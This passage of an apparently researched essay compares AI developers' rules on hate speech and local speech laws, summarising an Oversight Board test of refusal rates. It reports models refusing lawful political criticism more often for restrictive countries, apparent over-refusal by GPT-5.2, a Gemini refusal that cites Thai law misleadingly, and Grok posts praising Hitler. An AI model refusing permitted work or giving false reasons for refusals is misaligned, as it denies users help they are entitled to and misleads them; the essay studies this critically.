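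German law prohibits some things that the rule doesn't mention, such as Nazi symbols and slogans. The Nazi slogan "Everything for Germany" names no protected group. A separate root rule forbids praise for violent extremist agendas, which would cover a tribute to the Nazi regime but not necessarily a campaign speech that ends with the slogan. Indian law punishes malicious insults to religious beliefs, whereas the Spec protects groups of people. OpenAI would need local rules to cover either law fully.

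The Spec also protects majority groups. In its examples, the model refuses to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, and it writes an advertisement for a flatmate but leaves out "no white people". It agrees to include "no parents", since parents are not a protected group. German courts, by contrast, have declined to treat Germans as a protected group, and India's statute against caste atrocities protects only the listed castes and tribes.

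For teachers, the Spec can be more demanding than German law. In one example, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda calling an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful. An acceptable answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains that it dehumanises people. An answer breaks the rule if it gives only the quotation, its date and a remark that such slogans were common. The German exemption for teaching, in section 86(4), doesn't require a condemnation beside every quotation. The model may therefore explain what is wrong with a slogan when a teacher wants pupils to work that out for themselves.

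The Spec is more lenient about text the user supplies. The model may translate, summarise, classify or correct such text even if it would refuse to write it, and this exception appears to include hateful content. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text and that ordinary software can do most of these tasks. The exception helps moderators classify abusive posts and journalists translate speeches. But someone could also use it to translate an English pamphlet denying the Holocaust into German. Unlike a spelling correction, a translation gives the pamphlet new readers. The model should refuse if the user reveals an unlawful purpose, but a user who plans to hand out the pamphlet in Berlin has no reason to say so.

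### Versions for particular countries

OpenAI is testing versions of its global model that reflect local languages, laws and culture, through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Its statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) explains that most countries can't build a leading model themselves and would like to adapt an existing one. The only pilot the statement names is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which uses the local curriculum and teaching methods.

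The statement allows localisation to change a model's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". For example, if a government denies that a historical genocide took place, a version for that country could use the local language and, if the law required it, leave the subject out with a notice, but it could not present the denial as fact.

The Spec is less categorical. In the October 2025 version, localisation must not override the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement drops those words from the corresponding promise, although it still accepts that the law may require omissions. The exception matters most in countries that punish criticism of the government. The red lines, which apply to every deployment, prohibit using the models for "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI doesn't say whether a chatbot that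 refused to criticise a ruler would breach that prohibition.

Some of the promises, including the one about localisation, also apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles. A ministry that built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model could therefore be less open with users than ChatGPT is supposed to be.

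Estonia is an easy test, because a school curriculum rarely conflicts with freedom of speech. The news outlet Semafor has reported on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, where the law punishes insults to the state and its rulers. An Emirati version would show whether OpenAI follows such a law and whether it tells users when it does. The February statement mentions possible pilots with other countries but doesn't name the Emirates.

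### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. The constitution it published in January 2026 absolutely prohibits a short list of actions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Producing hateful speech is not on the list. When someone requests it, Claude has to weigh considerations including creative freedom, equal treatment and the rule of law.

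Anthropic lets operators, the companies that build products on Claude, restrict or widen the model's default behaviour within limits. Claude should generally follow an unusual restriction if there could be a legitimate business reason for it, so a German operator could ban Nazi slogans without justifying the ban. However, operators can't direct Claude to discriminate illegally against its users based on protected characteristics.

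The constitution has no rule for which country's law Claude should apply when the operator is in one country, the user in another and the intended readers in a third. It also requires less disclosure than the Spec. Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, but it need not tell them why.

Other companies' public rules on local law are mostly written for users. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to violate local laws, according to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. These terms help a company argue that the user is responsible for an unlawful leaflet, but they don't determine whether the model should write it.

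Some companies also state broader aims. xAI wants to "maximize" users' control, while Google's principles for AI refer to human rights. Neither aim settles whether a model should write religious satire for a user in India. The Oversight Board says it is unclear how AI companies handle national laws that conflict with international human rights standards.

### What happened when researchers asked for political criticism

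Published rules are also an unreliable guide to what models do. *SpecEval* (2025) compared models' behavior with their developers' specifications and reported significant gaps.

The Oversight Board tested behaviour directly in March 2026. It wanted to know whether laws against criticising rulers affect what models write for people outside the countries concerned. It chose ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and ten places in two groups:

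- **Restrictive:** Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them.
- **Permissive:** Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

For each place, the researchers picked four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. Of their seven requests, two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), and three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the target. The last two asked for a justification of violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing that violence. The researchers sent each request five times and, after technical failures, had 13,524 of a possible 14,000 answers.

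All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where the flyers and ordinary satire would be lawful. Most of the servers were in the United States. The researchers switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters and gave every model the same short instruction to be helpful and follow the user's request exactly. They used automatic classifiers to label refusals, and these agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample of 390 answers. A flyer or poem that praised the target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal, because the user had asked for criticism.

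On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests for critical material about permissive places and 34 percent about restrictive ones. The Board also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, places and targets. It compared the odds of refusal, meaning refusals divided by compliant answers. The raw percentages give this ratio:

(0.34 / 0.66) / (0.14 / 0.86) ≈ 3.2

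The fitted estimate was 8.6, higher than the raw one because it compares each model with itself, while the raw figures mix models that often refuse with others that never do. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, as expected with only ten places.

The average also hides large differences between models. The Board's text gives these refusal rates for critical material:

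| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A separate breakdown for Taiwan in the same report doesn't match these figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, apparently because someone swapped the labels. The individual results for those three companies may therefore be unreliable.

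Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king. When it refused a flyer about President Erdoğan, it wrote that it applied the same rule to any political figure, "regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro referred more directly to the law, in this case Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which punishes insults to the monarchy. It wrote to the Australian user that it couldn't produce content that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws".

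The Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused. Gemini's answer resembles the legal notice that OpenAI's Spec requires, but it would have misled the user, because Thai law did not generally govern a protest flyer in Australia. A disclosure rule is useful only if the notice comes from a record of the rules the company applied, because a model can easily generate a plausible but false legal reason.

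GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of places almost equally, but it may have refused too often in both. The October 2025 Spec allows political content for a broad audience and forbids content designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups. An ordinary protest flyer seems to be allowed, yet GPT-5.2 failed to provide the requested criticism about a quarter of the time.

### Why did the models refuse?

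Local law can't be the whole explanation. Turkey punishes insults to its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive countries. The models may have learned to treat anything connected with China's territorial claims as sensitive, regardless of Taiwan's own law.

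The user's safety is another possible reason. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57 percent of the explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive places. Such a warning could help someone in Bangkok, who might go to prison over a flyer. For a user in Brisbane, who faces much less danger, the model could write the flyer and add the warning.

The refusals may also stem from the training data. A government that controls the press influences what people publish about it, and developers train models on that text. A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 found material from Chinese state media in the data used to train language models, and further training on such material made a model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. A government could therefore affect a model without contacting its developer. However, the study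 concerned favourable opinions and does not establish why Claude or Gemini refused to write a flyer.

The Oversight Board examined only the models' answers, so it could not determine what caused the differences between them. It suspects that some of the smaller differences came from weak associations in the training data, and the more consistent ones from later training, when developers teach a model what to refuse. Deliberate restrictions are another possible cause.

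The Board's test was also limited to a handful of requests in one language from one country. It reached the models through cloud services, so its results may differ from what people see in ChatGPT or the Gemini app, where companies add instructions and filters. Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI, for example, began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the month the Board published its report.

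### Would hateful speech give the same result?

None of the Board's requests asked for hateful speech. A flyer against a king attacks a powerful person, while hate speech laws mainly protect groups. International human rights standards treat the two very differently. The 20-point gap therefore can't be used to estimate how often models refuse hateful requests in one country and grant them in another.

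The study does show that a model can apply different standards to different countries even when its user stays in the same place. All the requests came from Australia, and only the country they concerned changed. Similarly, a model might refuse to help with the satirical booklet about a religion's founder more often if it were set in India, simply because the model's training data contain many reports of Indian prosecutions for insulting religion. An English author writing about India would then face a restriction that Parliament rejected.

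The models refused violent requests at similar rates, however, rejecting 94 percent of those about permissive places and 92 percent of those about restrictive ones. They refused 41 percent of requests for opinions in both groups. This is probably because developers had trained most of the models to handle violence and political opinions the same way wherever the target was. Most developers also train their models to refuse open racial abuse, so refusals of those requests may be equally uniform. Responses are more likely to vary for borderline texts that the published rules don't clearly cover, such as the satire and the dry leaflet about the Holocaust. Even firm training doesn't guarantee uniformity. Grok 4 Fast refused 89 percent of the violent requests about restrictive places but only 61 percent of those about permissive ones.

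Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for hate speech laws. Researchers could request the four test statements from addresses in Germany, India and the United States, and separately change the country that each text concerns. Refusals that changed with the user's address would probably mean the company was applying local rules, while refusals that changed only with the country in the text would more likely reflect associations the model learned in training. The researchers would also need to use the companies' own chatbots, since local rules may exist only there, and repeat the requests in German and Hindi. For ChatGPT, they could also check whether an answer shortened because of German law includes the notice that OpenAI promised.

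## Should a model have one standard everywhere or a standard for each country?

OpenAI bans hateful content everywhere and adds restrictions where local law requires them. A developer could instead apply the strictest law to everyone, follow international human rights law, let each government set the model's values, or leave most decisions to users. The choice matters more for texts such as the religious satire, which England protects and India may punish, than for open racial abuse, which most developers' models refuse anyway.

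### Apply the strictest law everywhere

Nobody prominent seems to defend this rule on principle, but companies have a commercial reason to drift towards it. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, note that a company with a worldwide audience may want to avoid content that offends people in any region.

There is also a moral case for applying one strict standard everywhere. A developer rarely knows where a text will end up, since someone can write a leaflet in Chicago and hand it out in Berlin. If the model refuses to help, the user can still write the leaflet unaided, but if it helps, the people the leaflet attacks can't undo its effects. With a single standard, the model also gives all users the same answer, and the developer doesn't need to track where they are.

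A strictest-law rule would be a problem because some of the world's strictest speech laws protect rulers. In the Oversight Board's tests, models refused an Australian user's requests to criticise repressive governments more often than requests to criticise other governments. Suzor calls this result "censorship-by-proxy" in *An Export We Don’t Want*. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, the free speech scholar Calvert (2026) finds it troubling that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a protest against China or Saudi Arabia, although Australian law allows the protest. The cause of this pattern is unknown, but a strictest-law rule would make it company policy.

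A defender of the strictest-law rule could limit it to the hate speech laws of democracies. That would exclude laws against insulting kings, but English users would still lose satire that Parliament chose to protect. The developer would also need a standard for choosing which laws to copy, which the rule doesn't provide.

### Follow international human rights law

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most governments have already accepted, is a candidate for a single standard. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict this freedom only through a clear law that is necessary for, and proportionate to, a listed aim such as public order or the rights of others. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that the right to receive information covers AI output, and that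 people who share such output exercise their own right to impart information.

The Covenant binds states, so the case for applying it to companies rests on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Under Principle 23, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, companies should obey all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. If the two conflict, they should "seek ways to honour the principles" of human rights. According to the official commentary, if local conditions prevent a company from fully respecting those rights, it should go as far as it can and have evidence that it tried.

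The Oversight Board applies this principle to language models and asks AI companies to:

- publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model, from training to deployment
- publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights law
- tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and name the country and the restriction
- look for restrictions that a model has learned by accident, and correct them
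- pass information about these risks to the businesses and governments that build on the model

A company has to find accidental restrictions before it can tell users about them. For cases where a company must obey a restrictive law, the Board points to social media companies that block a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere.

Others want human rights in the training documents themselves. Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, notes that Anthropic's 2023 constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the 2026 version never uses the term "human rights". Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, accepts that the new text covers some of the same rights, including equal treatment and access to information, but finds that freedom of religion isn't clearly among them. A model deciding whether to mock a faith would need to consider that freedom.

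Critics can answer that human rights law is too vague to settle hard cases, such as the leaflet denying the Holocaust. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, has ruled out general bans on incorrect interpretations of past events. But in 1996 it accepted France's conviction of the academic Robert Faurisson for denying the gas chambers, because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. A developer could therefore cite the committee to justify either writing the leaflet or refusing to. Experts also disagree about what human rights law requires on much larger questions. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* concludes that it requires a ban on generative AI systems trained on unlawfully scraped web data, though that argument concerns privacy more than hate.

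Supporters reply that the law is precise enough to expose bad rules. Calvet-Bademunt has turned Article 19 into criteria that machine learning teams can check, though the criteria are for rules on disinformation, not hate speech. The Future of Free Speech (2025) examined the usage policies of eight AI companies, seven of which had rules on hate speech. Only Mistral AI listed the protected groups precisely, and its list includes caste. None of the seven explained which legitimate aim its restriction served. A company can fix these defects without deciding whether the Holocaust leaflet is lawful.

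Defying a government is harder than writing a better policy, partly because local employees bear much of the risk. In 2021 police visited Twitter's offices in and around Delhi after the company labelled a ruling-party spokesman's post as manipulated media. BIICL, a British legal research institute, lists a company's options when laws conflict: comply in another way, challenge the law in court, delay, practise "responsible non-compliance", or leave the country.

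### Add disclosed local rules to a global minimum

OpenAI is the clearest supporter of this approach, which lets a parliament decide questions on which democracies reasonably differ while the company's minimum rules stay fixed. Germans live under a law that their own representatives passed, and users in Chicago are unaffected. If something is removed from an answer to comply with the law, a notice tells the user, who can then look elsewhere or complain to a politician. OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT will identify any information it adds, so if a government required the official account of a massacre, readers could see which part came from the state.

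But a notice doesn't supply the missing content. A Turkish student who is told that the law prevents criticism of the president still doesn't have a flyer. And once a company can vary its answers by country, it is easier for another government to demand a variation.

OpenAI could reply that governments will make demands anyway and can block a chatbot that refuses. A service with clearly marked gaps may be worth more to that student than no service. This argument is convincing if the company has first tried to resist, but outsiders can judge that only if it publishes government requests, as the Board recommends.

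The minimum also needs a justification. OpenAI's ban on demeaning language is far stricter than American law, and no electorate voted for it. A company may set such a rule for its own product, but it can't defend the rule by saying that it defers to democratic decisions.

### Let each country control the model's values

OpenAI reports that governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI" that they can help build. Some may mean only local languages and data centres, so these requests are weak evidence that governments want to control a model's values. The Future of Free Speech (2025) describes Chinese rules that go further and require AI systems to conform to "socialist core values".

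The argument for national control starts from the fact that no model is neutral. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) cites research finding that many models lean towards the views of male, white, American, liberal and wealthy people. A country that adopts a foreign model therefore also adopts a foreign company's judgements about religion and insult. Its citizens may reasonably prefer that institutions they can vote out make those judgements.

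The main weakness of a standard for each country is that a government is not the same as its people. FIRE, an American free speech group, objects to engineers having to reshape their models for "every new political climate". FIRE was writing about pressure from American officials, but the objection applies to any country. In a 2025 test, The Future of Free Speech gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests. Only the two Chinese models refused to set out the arguments for a position, and all those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

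A democracy could respond by giving control to an independent body, as many do with public broadcasting. That would reduce the influence of the party in power, but a more basic difference would remain between controlling a model's values and passing a speech law. A statute prohibits particular acts, and a defendant can argue in court that it doesn't apply. Values trained into a model affect every answer, including help with a child's history homework, and no judge reviews them.

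### Leave responsibility with the user

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue that rules for chatbots should be looser than rules for social media. People have little control over their feeds, but they usually see hateful text from a chatbot only if they ask for it. A chatbot can also add context or opposing facts instead of refusing. They think a chatbot should refuse outright only when there is a solid public interest, such as preventing child sexual abuse material. In their 2024 test, chatbots refused 40 percent of 140 requests. All of them refused to write posts opposing transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, while most wrote posts in favour.

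FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* puts the principle more simply: a person decides what to ask, keep and share. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* adds that a restriction harms the user looking for information as well as the developer. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) quotes a Polish minister as saying that free speech belongs "to humans, not to artificial intelligence". AEI's point answers the minister too, because the person typing the request is human.

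The Future of Free Speech considers the First Amendment an impractical benchmark for a global service and treats human rights law as the minimum standard. It differs from the Oversight Board mainly in emphasis, focusing on companies' own overbroad rules while the Board focuses on the influence of governments.

A permissive default is easiest to defend when the user bears the risk. FIRE's essay is about adults who chose to have long conversations with ChatGPT and say they were harmed, but people attacked in a leaflet did not choose to be involved. The user is also not the only author of a chatbot's output. EFF has told an American court that developers' choices shape it, for example when they instruct annotators to reward answers that accept climate science. Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* argues that companies should therefore be responsible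 for what their systems write.

A defender can reply that most of the harm comes from distribution, where police and social media platforms can act against the person responsible. Such enforcement works fairly well against someone handing out leaflets in the street, but badly against anonymous accounts that post a thousand differently worded versions of a message. It fails for Grok's replies on X, which the chatbot publishes directly.

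Companies may already distinguish between setting out an argument and writing text for distribution. In the 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4 set out all 24 of the arguments requested but wrote only 58 percent of the 40 Facebook posts. Grok 4 fulfilled every request and ranked first for "free-speech culture", about three months after Grok's posts praising Hitler. The test left out unlawful requests, so a high score doesn't show that a model handles hate speech well.

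### Steering a model and reflecting a population

Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models represent people's differing values, helps to clarify what "a standard for each country" could mean. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies.
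- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

Overton pluralism suits a user who asks whether the law should protect religions from mockery, because the model can explain several views. It doesn't help when a user requests the satire itself, which the model must either write or refuse. Distributional pluralism would be worse, because if 10 percent of Indians would allow the satire, the model would write it on about one attempt in ten. Local rules therefore require a steerable model, one that applies the German or the Indian rule as instructed.

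Steering a model toward a perspective does not determine who chooses that perspective. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to exclude some perspectives, and give hate speech as an example, but acknowledge that the selection can be subjective or arbitrary. A global minimum standard is one way to make that selection.

A model can also match a country as a whole and be wrong about everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example that fits hate speech well. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 80 percent of one but 20 percent of the other would allow a certain joke. A model predicts the reverse:

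people: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

model: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

The model gets the national figure exactly right but is 60 points out for each group. A small minority is even easier to miss. If the second group is only a tenth of the population, national support for the joke is 74 percent. A model that applies the majority's 80 percent to everyone is 6 points out nationally but 60 points out for the minority. Among the studies that met their criteria, Wu and Bodhwani found none that tests whether a model covers the range of views within a country.

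Checking a model's answers may not reveal which standard it applied. In one area of organisational decision-making, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models made similarly accurate decisions but differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's policy. A model might likewise refuse a request for satire because of Indian law, or merely because it associates India with religious violence, and these two reasons would lead to different answers to some other requests.

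### Is a law evidence of harm?

The strictest-law rule makes most sense if a ban shows that the banned speech is dangerous. Some bans do reflect evidence of danger, but the German ban on glorifying Nazi rule rests on German history, and India's offence of insulting religion began as a response to one acquittal. Neither law is good evidence of how dangerous the same words would be in Canada.

The fact that a country's law permits certain speech is also poor evidence that the speech is safe. In *Snyder v. Phelps*, the US Supreme Court accepted that a funeral picket had added to a father's grief, but still ruled that the picket was protected speech.

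A law against certain speech is better evidence of the risk to the user than of the harm the speech causes. Someone who distributes a banned satire in Delhi could face a police investigation whether or not the satire hurts anybody. The argument for following local law requires only that the state has the authority to make the law, even if the law is wrong about harm. Under human rights law, however, the state has to show that a restriction is necessary, and the ban alone doesn't prove that.

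### Which laws deserve deference?

A law that a freely elected parliament has debated, and that independent courts can strike down, deserves more respect than a decree protecting a monarch. Its opponents can campaign against it, often using speech that an authoritarian law would forbid.

Somebody still has to decide which countries qualify. The Oversight Board sorted countries partly by ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation. Freedom House rated all five of the Board's restrictive places "not free" and all five of its permissive ones "free". India would fit neither group, because Freedom House downgraded it to "partly free" in 2021. Rankings also reflect the values of whoever compiles them. The Future of Free Speech scored the United States at 93.8 percent and India at 58.5 percent for protecting speech about and by AI. An organisation that campaigns against caste abuse might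 rank India above the United States.

Judging individual laws would be fairer than judging countries. Germany, a democracy, makes it a crime to disparage the federal president, while an authoritarian state may have a sensible law against inciting ethnic massacres. The developer could apply the Article 19 test to each law and publish its reasons, so that courts, governments and users could dispute them. This would still let a private company decide which laws to respect, but that is easier to defend than choosing to obey every government.

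### Does a country's law protect its minorities?

India's law against caste atrocities protects people whom a purely permissive model might help others humiliate. India's law against insulting religion has a more mixed record. In 2012 the Indian rationalist Sanal Edamaruku said that water dripping from a crucifix in Mumbai came from faulty plumbing. Catholic groups complained to the police under that law, and Edamaruku moved to Finland. Catholics and outspoken atheists are both small minorities in India, so the law can silence one minority while protecting another.

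National control is the riskiest option for minorities, because the majority or its government would set the values for everyone. A permissive default helps minorities speak harshly about their own treatment, but it helps their opponents speak just as harshly. A global minimum could protect minorities from abuse and also protect their own speech if it named the groups that local law neglects and allowed members to reclaim slurs. Companies would need to consult those groups to write it. A 2025 joint declaration by free expression monitors, published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, raises particular concern about the voices of women, minorities and people outside the West.

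### Are users wronged when answers differ?

With a standard for each country, a model may refuse to write a piece of satire for a user in Delhi that it would write for a user in London, and that is a loss for the user in Delhi. But the same words can be legal in one country and illegal in another. Few people think a hotel chain wrongs its German guests by obeying German fire regulations, and a refusal based on local law is similar if the law is justified and the refusal is disclosed.

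But speech is more personal than fire safety, and the complaint would be much stronger in three cases. The model may restrict users under a rule that doesn't apply to them, as with the protesters in Brisbane. The company may hide the reason for the restriction. Or the model may infer a user's country from their language or name, so that a British citizen who writes in Hindi gets less help than a neighbour who writes in English. This would treat people differently because of their apparent origin, which is the kind of unfairness hate speech rules are supposed to oppose.

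### A satire written in Germany for readers in India

Suppose a woman in Munich asks a chatbot for a comic booklet, in Hindi, that portrays the founder of a major religion as a fraud. She says a friend will sell it in Delhi. German law probably allows her to write it, but Indian law may punish it if the insult is deliberate and malicious. If she is an Indian citizen, India's criminal code also applies to what she does abroad.

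| Approach | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest law everywhere | Refuse | An Indian court might convict |
| International human rights law | Probably write | The booklet attacks a belief and doesn't incite hostility towards believers |
| Global minimum with local rules | Unclear | The developer must choose between the author's country and the readers' |
| National control | A German-run model probably writes it, and an Indian-run one may refuse | Which government controls the model she uses |
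| Permissive default | Write | She decides what to publish |

The answer under human rights law is uncertain. The UN Human Rights Committee regards bans on disrespect for religion as incompatible with the Covenant unless they target incitement. India would reply that its law punishes only malicious insults and exists to prevent disorder. National control gives India little protection here because the author can use a German model. OpenAI's rule on legal compliance depends on where the developer and the user are, which suggests that German law applies.

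The better answer is to write the booklet and warn her about Indian law. She is not asking for an attack on believers, and refusing would give Indian law an effect in Munich that it doesn't have under German law. The warning matters because her friend in Delhi, who never spoke to the chatbot, is the easiest person for the police to find.

Different facts would justify a different answer, even if the text were word for word the same. If she wanted the booklet for a town where mobs had just attacked followers of that religion, the context and the likelihood of violence would weigh heavily against writing it, even under human rights law.

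### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt warn that refusals may push users towards chatbots that specialise in hate, but they don't measure how many users switch. Researchers could compare the use of such chatbots before and after a large company tightens its rules. They could also find out whether refusals reduce the amount of hateful material in circulation, whether users read legal notices, and whether governments make more demands of companies that already vary answers by country.

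Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. People differ over how much risk to a minority is acceptable for the sake of free expression, whether believers have a claim to protection from mockery, and how far a majority may limit what everyone else can read. Whether a law deserves deference is partly a factual question, because researchers can document how police and courts use it, but how much abuse disqualifies it is a value judgement.

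Two people could therefore agree that the booklet would sell 500 copies, hurt many believers and cause no violence, yet disagree about whether the chatbot should write it.
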